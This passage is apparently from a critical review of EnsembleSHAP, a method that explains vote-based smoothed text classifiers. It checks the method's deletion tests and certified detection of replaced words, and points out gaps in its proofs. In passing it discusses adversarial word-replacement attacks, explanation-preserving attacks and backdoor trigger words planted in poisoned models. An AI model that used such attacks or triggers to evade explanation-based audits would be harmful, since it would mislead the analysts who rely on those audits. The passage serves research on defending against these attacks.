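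The defence doesn't cover the jailbreak tests, since Wang and Jia didn't fine-tune Vicuna-7B on masked prompts. It also doesn't settle how to delete a word. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the value used to fill the gaps in an image strongly affects both deletion scores and the ranking of methods. For text, the tester can remove a word and close the gap, or replace it with a blank that the classifier can still sample. Wang and Jia report results for only one form of deletion.

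*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) goes further and rejects deletion tests altogether, partly because deleting one feature can affect others. This happens in the vote, where a classifier that draws 46 of 231 words keeps each word 20% of the time, but if 46 words are deleted and it still draws 46, it keeps each remaining word 25% of the time. The change is the same for every method that deletes the same number of words, so it is a poor reason to distrust the comparison.

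*Noiser* (2025) instead criticizes deletion for treating every word on the list alike, whatever its score. It proposes a test that randomly masks parts of each word's internal representation in proportion to the word's importance. EnsembleSHAP would probably do badly on such a test without rescaling, because its scores differ so little within a long text that the test would mask all the words almost equally.

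The easiest improvement to Wang and Jia's tests would be to add a random control. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* compares each deletion with a random deletion of the same size. Doing the same here would show how many labels change merely because a fifth of the text is missing or because the vote was close. LIME's near-random lists suggest that this share is roughly 15% on SST-2, 10% on IMDB and 4% on AG News. EnsembleSHAP's deletions change far more labels on all three datasets.

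### Shapley values of the vote itself

Wang and Jia do not compare EnsembleSHAP with Shapley values computed on the smoothed classifier. All the competing methods explain the base model but are tested on the vote, so the results don't separate how well a method ranks words from whether it explains the right model. Estimating the smoothed classifier's Shapley values by sampling would take a million base-model runs per text, or 200 million for 200 texts, which explains the omission.

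Their theorem implies that the Shapley and EnsembleSHAP rankings are the same when both are computed exactly. The deletion and recovery tests use only the ranking, so the two methods would score the same on every text, except where they break ties between words differently. An experiment with exact values would therefore measure the effect of sampling error, and it would be practical for short sentences. Covering every four-word sub-sample of 200 sentences of 21 words would take about 1.2 million runs. If the exact ranking flipped a much larger fraction of labels than the 0.605 achieved with 1,000 random draws, users would know that drawing more sub-samples is worthwhile.

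The theorem doesn't cover masking in place, where only an experiment can show which of the two rankings does better.

Another useful comparison would be to fit a regression to the existing votes, which needs no new runs. This would give a ContextCite-like method that describes the vote instead of the base model. If it matched EnsembleSHAP on IMDB, ContextCite's shortfall of 0.10 would probably come from the lengths of the copies it uses. The regression might also do better than EnsembleSHAP, since it can get more precision from the same votes.

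The tests also need repeating on newer models. BERT dates from 2018 and Vicuna-7B from 2023, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations behind current systems. EnsembleSHAP needs only labels, so it would run unchanged on newer models. But a model that is better at guessing missing words from context would give the same label to more of the masked copies, so the differences between words would be smaller and harder to measure.

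## Can an attacker flip the label and keep the changed words out of the explanation?

An attacker who replaces a single word often can't flip the label and keep that word out of the explanation, if the classifier chooses between two labels and its original vote was not too close. Wang and Jia prove that, under a certain condition, the replaced word must appear among the top-ranked words for the new label. The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker replaces more words. For a 231-word review at a keep rate of 20%, it disappears at five replaced words unless the explanation lists nearly the whole text.

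### Attacks that flip the label and attacks that keep it

In an explanation-preserving attack, the attacker changes the input so that the classifier returns a wrong label while the explanation still looks the same. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) demonstrates this on classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings. The attack forces a label of the attacker's choice and keeps the explanation close to the one for the original label. An auditor who trusts decisions with stable, plausible explanations would accept the altered recording.

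Wang and Jia describe an attacker who replaces some words in a text so that the label changes but the replaced words get low importance scores. An analyst who reads only the highest-scoring words would then miss the edits.

Other attacks keep the label and change the explanation. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) attacks CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by making imperceptible changes to an image that steer the explanation map towards a chosen result. Most earlier guarantees for explanations address this kind of attack. Wang and Jia claim to be the first to prove a guarantee against attacks that flip the label.

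### Why a flipped label leaves traces in the votes

The proof is based on the votes that must change for the label to flip. Let Δ be the gap between the vote shares of the old and new labels before the attack.

1. With two labels, the new label must gain at least Δ/2 to win. If the vote was 60% to 40%, it must gain ten percentage points.
2. As in the prediction certificate, only copies that contain a replaced word can change their vote.
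3. The gained votes therefore raise the replaced words' scores for the new label.
4. An unreplaced word can gain only from copies that it shares with a replaced word. At a low keep rate, these are a small part of its copies.
5. If even the smallest possible rise lifts the replaced words above the level that enough unreplaced words could reach, some replaced words must be on the list.

An attacker who wants to keep the changed words out of the explanation would choose words with the lowest initial scores for the new label, because those scores would have to rise the most for the words to appear there. The proof assumes this worst case.

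### One replaced word

For a single replaced word and a list of e words, the condition is

dΔ/(2k) + A_min ≥ A_(e) + (k − 1)/(d − 1).

All inclusion shares here are for the new label and come from the original text. A_min is the lowest share of any word, and A_(e) is the e-th highest.

A text of d = 20 words with k = 4 words kept has 4,845 possible copies, and any given word appears in 969 of them. To close a vote gap of 0.2, the new label must gain a tenth of all copies, which equals half of those 969. If A_min = 0.30, the replaced word's share therefore rises by at least 0.50, from 0.30 or more to at least 0.80, which is above A_(e) = 0.45.

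Any other word appears in 153 of the same 969 copies, so its share can rise by at most 153/969, or 0.16. The e-th highest share among the unreplaced words can reach at most 0.61. Since 0.80 is greater than 0.61, the replaced word must be on the list, whatever word the attacker chose.

With the same shares and a gap below about 0.12, the condition fails because the attacker can flip the label by changing too few votes to show clearly in the explanation.

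The review "great acting but dull story" shows how a short list can miss a changed word. For "negative", the shares are 0.75 for "dull", 0.25 for each neutral word and 0 for "great", and the gap is 0.4. For a one-word list, the condition compares 0.50 with 1.00 and fails. If the attacker replaces "great" with a second "dull", both copies of "dull" get a share of 1.00 and tie for first place, so a one-word list might omit the replacement, but a two-word list includes it.

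This attack also shows that the guarantee is about finding the changed words, not about making the explanation look different. Before the attack, the review's first word, "great", ranks highest for "positive". Afterwards, its replacement, "dull", ties for highest for "negative". Software that compared only the highlighted positions might detect little change, although a person reading the highlighted word would notice that it was different.

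### Several replaced words

Now suppose the attacker replaces T words, and the user wants to know whether at least r of them must be on the list. If fewer than r are, at least T − r + 1 replaced words stay off it. The r − 1 that are on it can each absorb a rise in share of at most 1, and the hidden words must account for the rest. The condition becomes

[dΔ/(2k) − (r − 1) + L] / (T − r + 1) ≥ A_(e−r+1) + c_T,

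where L is the sum of the T − r + 1 lowest shares, and c_T is the chance that a copy containing a given unreplaced word also contains a replaced one.

For the 20-word text, replacing a second word removes the guarantee. With T = 2 and r = 1, the left side falls from 0.80 to 0.55, because two words now split the rise. The right side grows from 0.61 to 0.75. The gap would have to be about 0.36 to guarantee that even one of the two words is on the list.

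Wang and Jia also accept r if a second condition holds, which considers the unreplaced words together. A copy with a replaced word contains at most k − 1 others, so the unreplaced words together can gain at most k − 1 times as much as the replaced ones. This condition helps only with long lists, because even for one replaced word the list must contain more than k − 1 words. For a 231-word review with 46 words kept, that means more than 45.

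Both conditions can hold only if r − 1 is less than dΔ/(2k). At a 20% keep rate, dΔ/(2k) is at most about 2.5, so the theorem can guarantee a place on the list for no more than three replaced words, however many the attacker changes. TextFooler replaced about 14 words in the average IMDB review, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of them will be listed. EnsembleSHAP found some of them in tests, but no proof guarantees that it will.

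### Results on text

The certified detection rate is the largest r that passes, divided by T. Wang and Jia compute its average on SST-2, IMDB and AG News, with 10,000 sub-samples, a dropping rate of 80% and a confidence level of 99%. After the votes are collected, each combination of e and T takes 0.19 to 0.36 seconds per text.

The rate rises with the length of the list and falls as T grows, consistent with the condition. It also rises with N, because a larger N tightens the confidence bounds used in place of the exact shares. In the 20-word example, the two sides of the condition are 0.80 and 0.61 with exact shares. With 10,000 sub-samples, they are about 0.70 and 0.65, so the condition still holds. With 1,000 sub-samples, they are about 0.50 and 0.73, and the guarantee is lost.

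A higher dropping rate also improves certified detection. Wang and Jia explain this with the extreme case k = 1, in which each copy contains a single word. Changing a copy's vote then raises that word's share from 0 to 1 without raising any other word's share.

The averages also improve for another reason, which makes them harder to interpret. The prediction certificate implies that no single word can flip a label whose gap exceeds 2k/d, so a guarantee about what happens when one word flips the label never applies above that gap. The threshold is 0.4 at a 20% keep rate, and a two-label text exceeds it whenever the winning label gets more than 70% of the votes. At 10% the threshold falls to 0.2, so more texts exceed it unless their votes also become closer.

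The threshold can be lower still for a particular text. In the 20-word example, a gap above 0.28 would require even the lowest share to rise above 1, which is impossible.

The theorem assumes that a successful attack exists, but Wang and Jia average the rate over the whole test set and don't describe removing texts whose label cannot flip. For T = 1, such texts pass the condition almost automatically because the left side exceeds 1, and they then count as full detections.

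Including them is defensible if the average describes a combined guarantee that either the label stays the same or the list includes some of the changed words. But the prediction certificate already covers the first case, and a reader could easily mistake the average for the share of successful attacks in which the explanation lists changed words. The same problem affects their simulation, in which a larger vote gap gave a higher rate. Once the simulated gap exceeds 2k/d, changing a single word cannot flip the label, so no detection of a single changed word corresponds to a successful attack.

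### Results on image patches

Wang and Jia also treat square patches of an image as features. They fine-tune DINO, a pretrained image model, and draw 10,000 copies that each keep 5% of the patches. The explanation lists the top 5% of patches.

| Dataset | Accuracy | 1 changed patch | 3 changed patches | 5 changed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| ImageNette | 94% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
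| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

On ImageNette, the average doesn't support their description of the last figure as a guarantee to detect 84% of the manipulated patches when an attacker alters five. At this keep rate, altering one patch cannot flip a label whose gap exceeds about 0.10. The limit rises to roughly 0.29 for three patches and 0.45 for five.

Suppose 90% of ImageNette images have a gap above 0.10 and count as full detections. The other 10% would then need an average detection rate of only 0.6 for the overall average to reach 0.96. If 96% of the images had a gap that large, the overall average would be 0.96 even with no detections among the rest.

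With five changed patches, an image counts as fully detected only if its gap is at least 0.42, and its label cannot flip if the gap is above about 0.45. Almost all full detections must therefore come from images whose labels the attacker cannot flip. On ImageNette, at least a fifth of the images must be fully detected for the average detection rate to reach 0.84. Reporting the rate separately for images whose labels could flip would show how much protection the explanation itself adds.

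### Gaps in the proof

The claim that the new label must gain Δ/2 holds only with two labels. AG News has four, ImageNette has ten and ImageNet-100 has a hundred. Suppose a news item's votes are 40% Business, 30% Sci/Tech, 15% World and 15% Sports. An attacker moves six percentage points from Business to World and another six to Sports. Business falls to 28%, and Sci/Tech wins with its original 30%. The replaced word's share for Sci/Tech doesn't have to rise, although according to the proof it must rise by at least 0.25 at a 20% keep rate.

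A weaker bound repairs this step. The old label can lose at most q_T, the share of copies that contain a replaced word, so the new label must gain at least Δ − q_T, which replaces Δ/2. In the 20-word example, however, this required gain is zero, so the guarantee no longer holds. The gap would have to be 0.3 instead of 0.2 to restore the comparison of 0.80 with 0.61. The published rates for AG News and the three image datasets therefore need to be recomputed.

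The proof has another gap when the attacker replaces two or more words, even with two labels. It assumes that the replaced words' total score rises by at least as much as the new label's votes require. But a copy with two replaced words counts toward both words' scores. An attacker could gain extra votes in copies with one replaced word and lose some in copies with both. Those losses would reduce the total score by more than they reduce the vote count. At a 20% keep rate, only about 4% of copies contain both of two given words, so the correction needed is small for T = 2, but it grows with T. The condition for a single replaced word and two labels needs no correction.

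The theorem is also stated for an attacker who changes at most T words, but the proof assumes exactly T. This matters because if an attacker flips the label by changing one word, no list can contain three changed words. A user who doesn't know how many words changed has to check each possible number separately.

The guarantee applies to exact scores on the attacked text, but the user's list comes from a sample. In the 20-word example, the worst-case margin of 0.19 is several times the sampling error with 1,000 sub-samples, so the list would rarely miss the word. When a text barely passes, the margin is so small that sampling error could keep the word off the list.

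### Inserted words and planted triggers

Like the prediction certificate for masked texts, the theorem covers only word replacements, because inserting a word changes the length d. Wang and Jia's backdoor test inserts trigger words, so the theorem did not guarantee that EnsembleSHAP would find them.

The theorem holds for any base model, including one with a planted trigger, provided that the same model labels the text before and after the change. It therefore still applies when an attacker poisons the model and then replaces existing words with the trigger "cf". It doesn't cover changes to the model between the two votes, and it doesn't guarantee that the poisoned model labeled the original text correctly.

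### What an analyst can work out afterwards

The certificate requires the original text, since both the gap and the shares are computed from it. A developer can compute the certificate on a test set, but an analyst investigating a suspicious text usually has only the altered version.

The same reasoning works in reverse for one replaced word and two labels. Let Δ' be the current label's lead in the altered text. If replacing one word gave this label its victory, that word's copies must account for at least Δ'/2 of the vote. Its current inclusion share must therefore satisfy

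A_i ≥ dΔ'/(2k).

In a 20-word text with four words kept and a lead of 0.3, the responsible word must have a share of at least 0.75. Apart from sampling error, the analyst can rule out every word with a lower share without knowing the original text.

This works best against an attack that flips the label by a wide margin. TextFooler probably gives the new label only a small lead, and a lead of 0.02 lowers the threshold to 0.05, which would rule out almost no words.

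### Guarantees when the label stays the same

If the label doesn't flip, the theorem doesn't limit where the changed words rank, because the attacker doesn't have to move any votes to the other label. A replaced word can then end up anywhere in the ranking, but part of the proof still limits how far the other words can move. Replacing one word can shift an unreplaced word's inclusion share by at most (k − 1)/(d − 1) in either direction, because copies that contain the unreplaced word but not the replaced one stay the same. For a 231-word review with 46 words kept, the limit is about 0.20. Inclusion shares in a long review often differ by much less than this, so an attacker could reorder most of the list without exceeding the limit.

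Researchers have proved other stability guarantees, which limit how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. These address attacks that keep the label but change the explanation, so they don't help when the attacker wants the explanation to stay the same.

Lin, Covert and Lee, in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), prove such a limit for methods that score features by removing them. They assume that the model is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. If the method fills removed features with fixed values, the explanation φ satisfies

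‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖ ≤ L × h × ‖x − x'‖,

where the double bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. The factor h is 2√d for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and leave-one-out, and √d for RISE's average over inputs that include the feature.

With 231 features and L = 1, an input change of length 0.01 could change the vector of Shapley values by up to 0.30. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds often greatly overestimate the change. They also used the result to make Shapley explanations more stable in tests on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, by training with weight decay, which penalises large weights and encourages a smaller L.

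The bound fits voting classifiers poorly. A base model that returns labels can change its label after a tiny change in its numerical input, so the vote share isn't Lipschitz in general. Replacing a word is also rarely a small change in the numbers that represent the text.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels, whereas earlier certificates gave one similarity figure for the whole image. Their method treats an explanation as a map with two classes:

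1. Mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
2. Add random Gaussian noise to the image, recompute the map and repeat many times.
3. Certify a pixel if it falls in the same class with a probability above a threshold τ, and abstain otherwise.

The class of a certified pixel cannot change within a distance of R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) from the original image, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75 give a radius of 0.17. Raising τ increases the radius but certifies fewer pixels. The guarantee applies to the map built from the noisy images, which can differ from the explanation method's original map.

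Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers. They measured how many pixels each method could certify, whether the certified pixels were in the right part of the image, and how much the model's confidence fell when those pixels were deleted. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output backwards through a network, gave the best balance. RISE's result is encouraging for EnsembleSHAP, which uses nearly the same average, but the test covered small changes to pixel values, not replaced words.

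Certifying EnsembleSHAP this way would also remove its cost advantage, because every noisy input would need its own vote.
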